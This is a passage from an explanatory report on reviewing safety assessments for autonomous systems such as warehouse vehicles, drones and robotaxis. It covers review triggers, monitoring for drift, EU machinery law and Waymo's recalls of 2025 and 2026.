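Research is difficult partly because companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. What outsiders can check depends on the type of record:

| Record | Who normally sees it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace risk assessment | Employer, staff and inspectors | Usually nothing |
| Drone operator's SORA evidence | Operator and aviation authority | The rating, if the operator reveals its inputs |
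| US robotaxi crash reports | Company, regulator and largely the public | Types of crash, but rates only if the company publishes its mileage |
| US recall filing | Everyone | The stated defect and remedy, but not the full test results |
| Full safety case | Company, and sometimes an assessor or regulator | Usually only a summary, if there is one |

Outside researchers can calculate Waymo's crash rates because the company publishes its mileage. They still can't check its full argument for releasing a particular software version, or the unnamed model it used to compare its car with a human driver in the Santa Monica collision.

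Regulators can demand more documentation during an investigation, but by then someone may already be hurt. Even a regulator with the whole file needs staff who can question a dataset or rerun a test.

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some material. Detailed test results could help competitors, and a list of a detector's blind spots could help someone attack it. But a company could still publish its main claim, the software version, the operating conditions, the key assumptions and a summary of unresolved doubts, while an independent assessor checks the rest. There is much less reason for secrecy inside the warehouse, so the pickers should be able to read all of H-07, including the line about dust.

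## When and how to review the assessment

The warehouse must reopen entry H-07 in its hazard log if the software, shelving or lighting changes, or if a vehicle touches anyone. Every entry needs review triggers like these, and HSE gives a general list to start from. It also suits autonomous systems, although some of the changes are harder to notice:

| HSE's trigger | Equivalent for an autonomous system |
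|---|---|
| Controls may no longer be effective | The detector misses more people, or a dirty scanner reacts late |
| A process changes | A software release, retraining, a new map or route, or a move to a new site |
| Equipment or substances change | A new camera or computer, or a floor polish that reflects laser light |
| Staff change | New uniforms, agency pickers who have never worked near the vehicle, or fewer remote operators |
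| Workers spot a problem | Pickers notice that the vehicle passes closer than it used to |
| An accident or near miss happens | Contact or an emergency stop, here or at another site with the same software |

For robotaxis and drones, the list should also include changes in public behaviour. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop for them, more may step out in front of one, and the original estimate of how often this happens would then be too low.

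The purchase contract should require the supplier to tell the employer about every update, so that the employer can review it. The contract should also let the site keep the old version until someone has approved the new one. Approval needs a deadline, because the update may fix a dangerous fault.

### Working out what a change affects

IET recommends an impact analysis before any modification or upgrade, in line with IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Suppose the manufacturer retrains person detector 4.2 with 10,000 extra images of people in dim light and releases the result as version 4.3. The analysis might go like this:

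1. Describe the change. The description covers the new images, the training method and the computer that runs the detector, as well as the version number.
2. Trace everything that uses the detector's output. Here, that includes the braking software, the route planner and the counter that logs near misses.
3. Find the hazards and evidence that depend on those parts. H-07 relies on a 2% miss rate measured with version 4.2, so that figure needs new evidence. Tests of the safety scanner and the motor speed limit remain valid because neither uses the detector.
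4. Look for new hazards. The vehicle might now brake sharply for coats hanging in dark corners, and a vehicle behind could run into it.
5. Retest. IET suggests automated regression tests, which repeat earlier tests against the original pass criteria. The team would also add tests in dim light.
6. Accept the new version, restrict it or reject it, then update the log. The team keeps version 4.2 in case it has to go back.

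The original pass criteria may be too weak to detect a worse version. Version 4.2 missed four of 200 crouching people. If the team accepts version 4.3 when it misses no more than four of 200, a version with a true miss rate of 4% would still pass about 10% of the time, and a version with a true miss rate of 2%, the rate measured for 4.2, would fail about 37% of the time.

Running both versions on the same recorded scenes gives a better comparison because the team can examine every scene that only the new version gets wrong. If version 4.3 corrects 30 errors and makes 10 new ones, its total score improves even if all 10 involve people crouching.

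Step 2 is much harder for a learned component. When a programmer edits a rule, an engineer can usually work out which cases the edit affects. Retraining can adjust parameters throughout a network, so the network's output for any image might change, including images taken in bright light.

Engineers may also have tuned other components around the old detector's errors. Suppose version 4.2 reported people as 20 centimetres closer than they were, and engineers tuned the route planner to keep a reported gap of 50 centimetres, so the real gap was 70 centimetres. If version 4.3 measures distance correctly, the vehicle will pass 20 centimetres closer to people, even though the detector has improved and the planner is unchanged.

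Five components with two versions each can be combined in 32 ways, and a fleet partway through an update may contain several of these combinations. The manufacturer can avoid many of them by testing and releasing all the components as one set. The employer can also choose a vehicle whose most important precautions don't use the detector, so that fewer log entries need new evidence after each update.

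### Monitoring between reviews

Monitoring can show whether the assumptions in the log still hold. Each indicator needs a threshold, which the team should set before it sees the data, and a named person who must act on it. For H-07, the indicators might be:

| Assumption | Indicator | Reopen the entry if |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses 2% of crouching people | Scanner has to stop the vehicle for someone crouching | This happens four or more times in a quarter |
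| People crouch in the vehicle's path 200 times a year | Count from ceiling cameras | There are 28 or more cases in a month |
| Scanner fails once in 1,000 times | Monthly test with a dummy | It fails once |
| Detector and scanner fail for unrelated reasons | Dust level in the aisles | It exceeds the highest level tested |
| Vehicle runs detector 4.2 | Version number at the start of each shift | The number is different |

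The version check works immediately, but a change in the miss rate can take years to show up. Suppose the rate doubles from 2% to 4%:

1. Over 500 encounters with crouching people, the scanner would have to stop the vehicle ten times on average at the old rate and 20 times at the new one.
2. At the old rate, 16 or more stops would happen by chance just under 5% of the time, so 16 is a reasonable threshold.
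3. At the doubled rate, the count would reach 16 about 84% of the time.
4. With 200 encounters a year, 500 encounters take two and a half years.

If the scanner works as well as assumed in the log, the chance of a collision during that time is about 2%. But if dust makes the scanner miss one in ten of the people the detector misses, the vehicle would hit about two people before the test was complete.

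The log's quarterly threshold would take about seven quarters on average to detect the doubling, with a false alarm about once in 13 years. A running score called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) does slightly better. It starts at zero, rises by 0.69 for each miss and falls by 0.02 for each successful detection, but never goes below zero. These steps are the natural logarithms of 0.04/0.02 and 0.96/0.98, which compare how likely each result is at miss rates of 4% and 2%. If the alarm is set at 3, the score would detect the doubling after about a year and a half on average and give a false alarm roughly once in 19 years.

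A manufacturer with data from 50 similar sites would collect 500 encounters in about 18 days. Pooling the data works well for detecting a bad release that affects every site, but if drift doubles the miss rate at one site, the pooled rate rises by only 2%.

Staged tests are another way to get results sooner. At two minutes each, 500 tests with crouching dummies would take about 17 hours. IET similarly suggests testing the accuracy and precision of AI at regular intervals when it takes over work that requires a competent person.

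Engineers can also look for drift in the detector's input. Suppose they check 200 camera images a week and usually find ten people without high-visibility jackets. If the company changes its uniforms and the count jumps to 40, the change is obvious within a week, because chance normally moves the count by only about three. The detector may still work well with the new uniforms, so the next step is a staged test. A rare but dangerous change, such as people crouching behind trolleys, may barely affect the weekly sample.

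### Risks that reviews can miss

Chambers concludes that periodic and trigger-based reassessment can both miss some time-varying risks in AI-controlled systems. If a detector starts to deteriorate in February, a review held every January could come 11 months too late. A trigger might also miss gradual changes, such as lamps dimming and floors wearing, because no single event prompts a review.

The conclusion is plausible, but the conceptual AGV study it comes from did not measure how often reviews miss such risks. Chambers also recommends moving from one-off assessments to "trigger-based" and lifecycle-based safety management. This makes sense if continuous measurements activate the triggers, and Chambers's proposals include drift detection, retraining triggers and bias checks.

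Every retrained version needs its own impact analysis. If drift prompts retraining every month and each analysis takes six weeks, the assessment will never catch up. The company then has to update the system less often, speed up the analysis or limit what an update can change.

### Assessing a system that keeps adapting

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, sort adaptations by how they affect safety. The warehouse examples here are invented:

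| Type | What the system does | Example | When someone or something checks that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes changes that don't affect safety functions | Changes when it recharges | Before use |
| I | Chooses from options that are safe in all conditions | Travels at 0.3 or 0.5 metres per second | Before use |
| II | Chooses from options that are safe only in certain conditions | Travels at 1 metre per second if the aisle is empty | Before use, with a check of conditions during operation |
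| III | Uses options that nobody could assess in advance | Learns a new way to pass people | During operation |

Type I sets limits on change in advance. Engineers test both speeds thoroughly, and the vehicle can then switch between them without a new review. This approach is the easiest to defend, but it works best for things that are simple to limit, such as speed or location. No simple limit can guarantee that a retrained detector will still recognise someone crouching. The surroundings can also change, so an option that was safe in every aisle last year may be unsafe after the employer moves the shelving.

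Types II and III rely on the system to assess risk while it operates. IET compares this to the short safety talk that workers may have just before a job to update the original assessment for conditions on the day. Diemert and Weber describe several methods that combine advance analysis with checks during operation. In one, sensor data updates the probabilities in a fault tree. In another, each component has a conditional safety certificate, and software combines the certificates to check whether the whole system meets its safety target. For example, the vehicle's brakes might have a certificate for a certain stopping distance on a dry floor. If the floor is wet, the certificate no longer applies and the vehicle has to slow down.

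These checks can respond in seconds, while a human review may take weeks. But they cover only conditions the system can measure and hazards engineers have already described. A vehicle without a dust sensor can't detect that dust has made its scanner unreliable. Diemert and Weber add that most existing methods assume the software making the changes works correctly.

Their own proposal extends STPA, which examines unsafe commands, to that software. They treat adaptation as a second control loop above the one that drives the machine:

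Machine and surroundings → monitor → analyser → planner → executor → machine's settings

The four software parts share a store of knowledge about the machine, its surroundings and its goals. The analyst asks STPA's usual questions about each part. In the warehouse, the monitor might be late to report that a picker has entered an aisle, and the planner would then choose 1 metre per second as if the aisle were empty. Even a Type 0 change needs some analysis, since a monitor that requests too much data could slow down a safety-critical task on the same computer.

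Diemert and Weber tried the method on a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle. For the underwater vehicle, they found three hazards, 45 unsafe commands and 60 scenarios that could lead to them, and proposed 50 precautions. In one scenario, a sensor slows down and the software chooses a new speed using an inaccurate model of how speed affects the sensor. The vehicle speeds up and records bad data.

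The results show that the method can be used on such systems, but the researchers did all the analysis themselves, and the water heater was their own toy example. They did not test whether other analysts would get similar results or whether the method finds more than ordinary STPA. It also seems better suited to software that chooses between settings than to a network that adjusts millions of parameters, where there may be no separate plan to inspect.

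The method partly answers Chambers's objection, because engineers can analyse how a system changes without predicting every change, but they still need evidence about the changes themselves. For a vehicle that works near people, it would be sensible to restrict safety functions to Types 0 and I, allow Type II where the system can reliably check the conditions, and permit Type III only within limits that the learned software can't override.

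### What the law treats as a modification

The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. None of the amendments listed in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changes that date. The law would cover the warehouse vehicle, but it largely excludes road vehicles and aircraft, which have their own rules.

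Before selling a machine with "self-evolving" behaviour, the manufacturer must assess the foreseeable hazards of its intended evolution. The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Even while the machine is learning, neither it nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation. The law therefore requires limits to be set in advance, which is the most dependable of the approaches above.

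The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software is installed. It must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years. If it has self-evolving behaviour, it must keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. These records are for national authorities checking compliance, so an employer that wants them for its own reviews should ask for access in the purchase contract.

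An unplanned change that makes a machine more dangerous is a "substantial modification" only if the machine then needs either guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

A business that makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine and has to assess its conformity again. Suppose the warehouse retrains the detector without the manufacturer's approval, and the new version misses more people. The change is probably a substantial modification if the remedy is an extra scanner wired into the safety control system, but probably not if a painted walkway is enough, even though the risk rose by the same amount. A planned update from the manufacturer never counts, however much it increases the risk. The legal test is therefore too narrow to determine when to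 review the assessment, and the employer should reopen it in all three cases.

Official guidance may clarify the definition of substantial modification, but the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) describes progress on the topic as slow.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made the machinery law the main framework for AI that performs safety functions in machines. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add requirements that reflect those in the EU's AI Act. These will include monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents, so manufacturers should eventually have to look for some problems that an individual employer would struggle to detect. A document published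 by the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the machinery law and the 2026 amendment also apply in Northern Ireland.

Under British drone law, an operator in the specific category must apply for an updated authorisation if the operation or the safety measures listed in its authorisation change significantly. A software update can be such a change. For example, raising the delivery drone's top speed from 30 to 36 metres per second would move it to the next column of the SORA table and raise its SAIL from IV to V. Retraining the software that chooses emergency landing sites would not change any number in the table, but it could make a crash much more dangerous. The operator therefore also has to check whether an update affects the evidence behind its authorisation.

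### Crash reports in the United States

A standing order from NHTSA requires named companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. The current version, which took effect on 16 June 2025, applies if the automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The reporting criteria include a death, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment, a vehicle being towed away, and property damage above a set level.

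Companies must report the most severe types of crash within five days of learning about them and less severe ones monthly. NHTSA says the 2025 changes also ended monthly reports from companies with no crashes to report, most duplicate reports of the same crash, and scheduled updates with no new information. These duties apply only to companies that NHTSA has served with the order.

These reports can help other companies and researchers find hazards they have missed. They are less reliable for tracking trends, because a fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 may only reflect the new damage threshold. The order also doesn't cover dangerous behaviour that causes no crash. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin without hitting anyone. A company that reviewed its assessment only after reportable crashes would have had no reason to review it after this incident.

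## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 as a record of repeated review

Waymo reviews incidents that don't involve a crash, and several of those reviews have led to recalls. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA and explain the remedy, so each recall leaves a dated public record of what the company noticed, when it acted and what it changed. The records from 2025 and 2026 show two hazards that recurred after Waymo had installed a fix: cars driving past stopped school buses and cars entering closed freeway lanes.

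For a privately owned car, a recall usually means a letter and a trip to a dealer. Waymo owns its whole fleet and installs new software itself, so a recall is mostly a fleet-wide software change, which the company may finish before it files the recall. The school-bus recall involved new software that all 3,067 robotaxis already had, although Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reported that the recall removed them from the road. The number in a recall is roughly the number of cars running the software, not the number that drove improperly.

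### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too soon. The company explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in and the regulator publishes:

1. The car slows or stops for the bus.
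2. A separate feature checks whether the car is in the way of a "priority vehicle", a group that includes public buses and school buses.
3. The software wrongly concludes that the car is blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car moves off to clear the way, while the stop arm is still out.

The feature in step 2 was not new, but the error in step 3 appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A change-impact analysis would have had to trace the new predictions through the priority-vehicle feature to the school-bus hazard. Any earlier evidence that the cars waited for school buses came from software that made different predictions, so the assumption that the record describes the system in use failed.

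| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since first known event |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | The August release reaches most of the fleet | |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule | 38 |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages | 44–56 |
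| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall | 79 |

Waymo's monitoring detected the event of 22 September, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and past children getting off. A television station broadcast video of the incident, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason for opening the investigation. The two accounts may describe the same event, although the car slowed to 5 mph in the first and stopped in the second.

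NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. At that rate, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the installation. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. The company knows of 12 traffic citations linked to this behaviour, all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

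The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email of 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had done so, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. The Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, Waymo declined the district's request without explaining why.

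### Did the school-bus fix work?

Waymo's cars never stopped driving near schools, so the question is what evidence justified continuing. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the fix but gives no test results. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

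Citations alone could not have supported that claim so early. Twelve citations in 50 days is about 1.7 a week. The Safety Board met 15 days after Waymo had finished installing the fix, by which time the old rate would have produced another 3.6 on average. If the rate had not changed, the chance of no citations in those 15 days would be about 3%, so having none would be good evidence of some improvement. Showing that the rate had fallen by at least 90% would take about 18 weeks without a citation. Tests and simulations could provide evidence sooner, but outsiders would need to see them.

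The Austin district told NHTSA that five incidents took place in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

That explanation cannot apply to the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, which followed a remote agent's wrong answer and had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall. Fixing the priority-vehicle feature had removed one cause of the hazard, but the hazard remained. The company should therefore keep the entry for "car passes a stopped school bus" open in its hazard log until it has checked every cause it can find, including mistakes by its own staff.

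On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo completed the fix. NHTSA now wants to know what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

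Neither statement settles the matter. The period before the fix lasted about nine weeks from the broad release of the faulty software, while the period after it lasted almost a year, during which the fleet grew. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cars passed 8 stopped buses illegally before the fix and 12 after it:

| | Incidents | Stopped buses encountered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
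| After, if encounters were common | 12 | 150,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| After, if encounters were rare | 12 | 25,000 | About 1 in 2,100 |

In both versions, 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but in one the rate fell by 80% and in the other it rose. As for Waymo's reply, the months since March include the summer, when most schools are closed and few school buses are on the road. A car can also break the law without getting a ticket, as the first known event shows. Still, if the company's statement is complete, eight months without a citation is much better than 12 in 50 days, and the software may have improved considerably since the winter.

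### Freeway closures

The first freeway events happened in Phoenix. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April, nine days after the first event, and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it identified and responded to closures. An earlier restriction might have prevented the five events on 19 April, though the public chronology does not show when the company learned of the first.

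On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard, or both. In The Washington Times (2026), a passenger said that the car "started freaking out" as it approached the point where the lanes merged. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

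The company's Safety Board first discussed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and the affected software went back to March 2022. An update had introduced the school-bus defect, but this weakness may have been present for four years before the cars met the conditions that exposed it. A company that reopened its assessment only after software changes could have missed it. The assumption that the record matched reality failed again, this time because the road had changed, as a freeway does when cones close one lane.

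Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. The remedy had several parts:

- The software got better at recognising freeway construction zones.
- It gave them more priority over other freeway hazards.
- The car slowed down if it detected that it might be in one.
- Waymo improved how it identified planned closures in advance.
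- Remote staff could do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

Most of these five protection layers depend on the car recognising the construction zone, so they are not independent. If the car does not recognise the zone, it will not avoid it or slow down for it, and may not ask for help. The list of planned closures is more independent because it can come from road authorities and does not rely on the car's sensors, but it cannot include a lane that a crew closed ten minutes ago.

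Waymo stopped freeway driving for 37 days and resumed it nine days after the first cars received new software. The recall report describes what changed but contains no test results, so the public cannot tell what evidence justified resuming. It would be useful to know how many closures the cars had handled correctly with a safety driver on board. As with the fallback tests for controllability, demonstrating a 99% success rate would take 299 successes in a row, each at a different closure. Seven cars driving past the same cones would count as little more than one test, because they run the same software and encounter almost the same scene.

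### The closures return

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. An update on 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the company's new recall report, which Wilkins (2026) quotes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars drove into a coned-off construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

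The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from testing or operating on freeways from 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department concluded that Waymo's freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering zones where construction workers were present. The department also noted that the latest events came after the restrictions and corrective actions of the spring.

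Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets, as Weaver (2026) reported on 18 November in *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*. The next day, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

The second failure concerned likelihood. When Waymo resumed in June, it had in effect judged that its remedy made further entries into closed lanes rare enough to accept. The 11 entries in six weeks contradicted that judgement. The June software may still have helped, since the fleet was larger by autumn and nobody outside the company knows how many closed lanes the cars avoided.

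California has changed who decides when the evidence is sufficient. In June, Waymo decided through internal review when its cars could return to the freeway. The company now has to show the state that it has taken effective corrective action. Outsiders can therefore question the evidence, although a regulator may find it hard to refuse plausible test results if it has not specified in advance what it will accept.

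### Flooded roads

Waymo dealt with a third hazard, flooded roads, by restricting where its cars could go before it had a software fix. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to drive through, but the car only slowed down and kept going. Under ISO 21448, this looks like an insufficiency of specification, because the car detected the danger but its response relied on the false assumption that slowing down would be enough.

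On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to further restrict driving at times and in places where its cars were likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covering 3,791 vehicles, followed on 6 May.

This precaution is more dependable than a quick software change because it does not depend on the software learning to judge water. But a weather control does not cover flooding from a burst water main, and a map of roads that flood will omit one that has never flooded before. Waymo described the precaution as an interim remedy, and NHTSA told the company to file an amended report once it had a final one. The May report offers no evidence to support driving in the excluded conditions again, because Waymo was not yet proposing to do so.

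### Were the fixes accepted too early?

Waymo's reviews differed most in how soon they produced a precaution:

| Hazard | First event | Time to first precaution | Time to recall filing | Time to fleet-wide software fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | 44 days | 79 days | 56 days |
| Freeway closures, spring | 11 April 2026 | At least 9 days | 67 days | 79 days |
| Freeway closures, autumn | 1 October 2026 | About 36 days | About 49 days | Not ready by the end of November |
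| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | 16 days | Not ready when the recall was filed |

Waymo can argue that its monitoring worked. The company found the school-bus pattern within weeks, traced it to a specific software interaction, and installed a fix more than three weeks before filing the recall. It reported no collisions in the school-bus events covered by the recall or in the closed-lane events. It also said that a car passing a school bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians. Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and points to its low overall crash rates.

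Keeping driverless cars off the road also has a drawback, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead, and human drivers pass school buses too. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, including the Waymo. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall, although the report gives no figures.

The lack of collisions is welcome, but it is limited evidence of safety. The recall reports list 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones across the spring and autumn. Even if these entries were independent, having no collisions in 24 would be consistent with a collision rate of up to about 12%. The entries came in clusters, so the true upper limit is higher. The cars may also have avoided collisions because they entered parts of the zones where nobody was working.

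Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a second recall filed on 19 November, which concerns junctions where people direct traffic by hand. A Waymo had followed a police officer's directions, but then collided after the officer was temporarily obstructed. If the car stopped following the directions because it could no longer detect the officer, it made the same kind of error as the AGV that released its brake when a worker crouched out of view. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November, so this filing also came after the fix.

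Critics accept that Waymo found the problems but object to how quickly it trusted its solutions. The Austin district wanted the cars kept away from children until the company showed that its fix worked. California's regulator made a similar point about freeways, noting that earlier corrective actions had failed.

The critics have the stronger case on freeways. Waymo twice restricted freeway driving and changed its operation or software, and its cars then entered closed lanes again. By the autumn, the company had good reason to require more evidence for a fix than it had in the spring. Yet it kept driving after the first new lane entries and relied on an update that failed to prevent three more within days. The evidence on school buses is less clear, because incidents after the fix may have had other causes and the rate may have fallen.

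The flood response suggests that, for all three hazards, a company could do better by restricting operating conditions on the first day, finding the cause, testing the remedy against a standard set beforehand, and only then lifting the restriction. For the school bus hazard, Waymo could have avoided streets around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, though this would have made trips longer and lost some business. It would not have covered every bus stop, but it would have reduced exposure during the six weeks before the first cars received the fix.

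### What the filings leave out

The most important missing figure is exposure. To work out how often a car fails to wait for a stopped school bus, an analyst needs to know how many stopped school buses it has met. For freeways, the analyst needs to know how many closed lanes it has met. Waymo's mileage is a poor substitute, since a million miles at night may include no school buses.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (NHTSA, 2025), a letter of 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. It also requested video, the software version in use at each incident, all relevant design changes since March 2020, and the criteria the car or a remote agent uses to decide that the car may proceed. Investigators could use the answers to compare versions and separate software errors from human ones, but the public recall report contains almost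 none of this information.

The full number of incidents is also missing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator marked both the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential. The total cannot be worked out from the published figures because they count different things. Waymo's 12 citations concern one software behaviour, while Austin's school district documented 19 violations, whatever their cause, and Atlanta's schools recorded six. Adding them could count some incidents twice and would still omit any that nobody recorded.

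Some incidents may be missing from Waymo's records. A car that does not recognise a closed lane may drive through it without recording anything unusual, just as a factory vehicle may fail to log a near miss. In Austin, school bus cameras provide an independent check because they can record any vehicle that passes the stop arm. To find these incidents on freeways, Waymo would need reports from road crews, police and passengers, and would also need to compare its cars' routes with the authorities' records of closed lanes.
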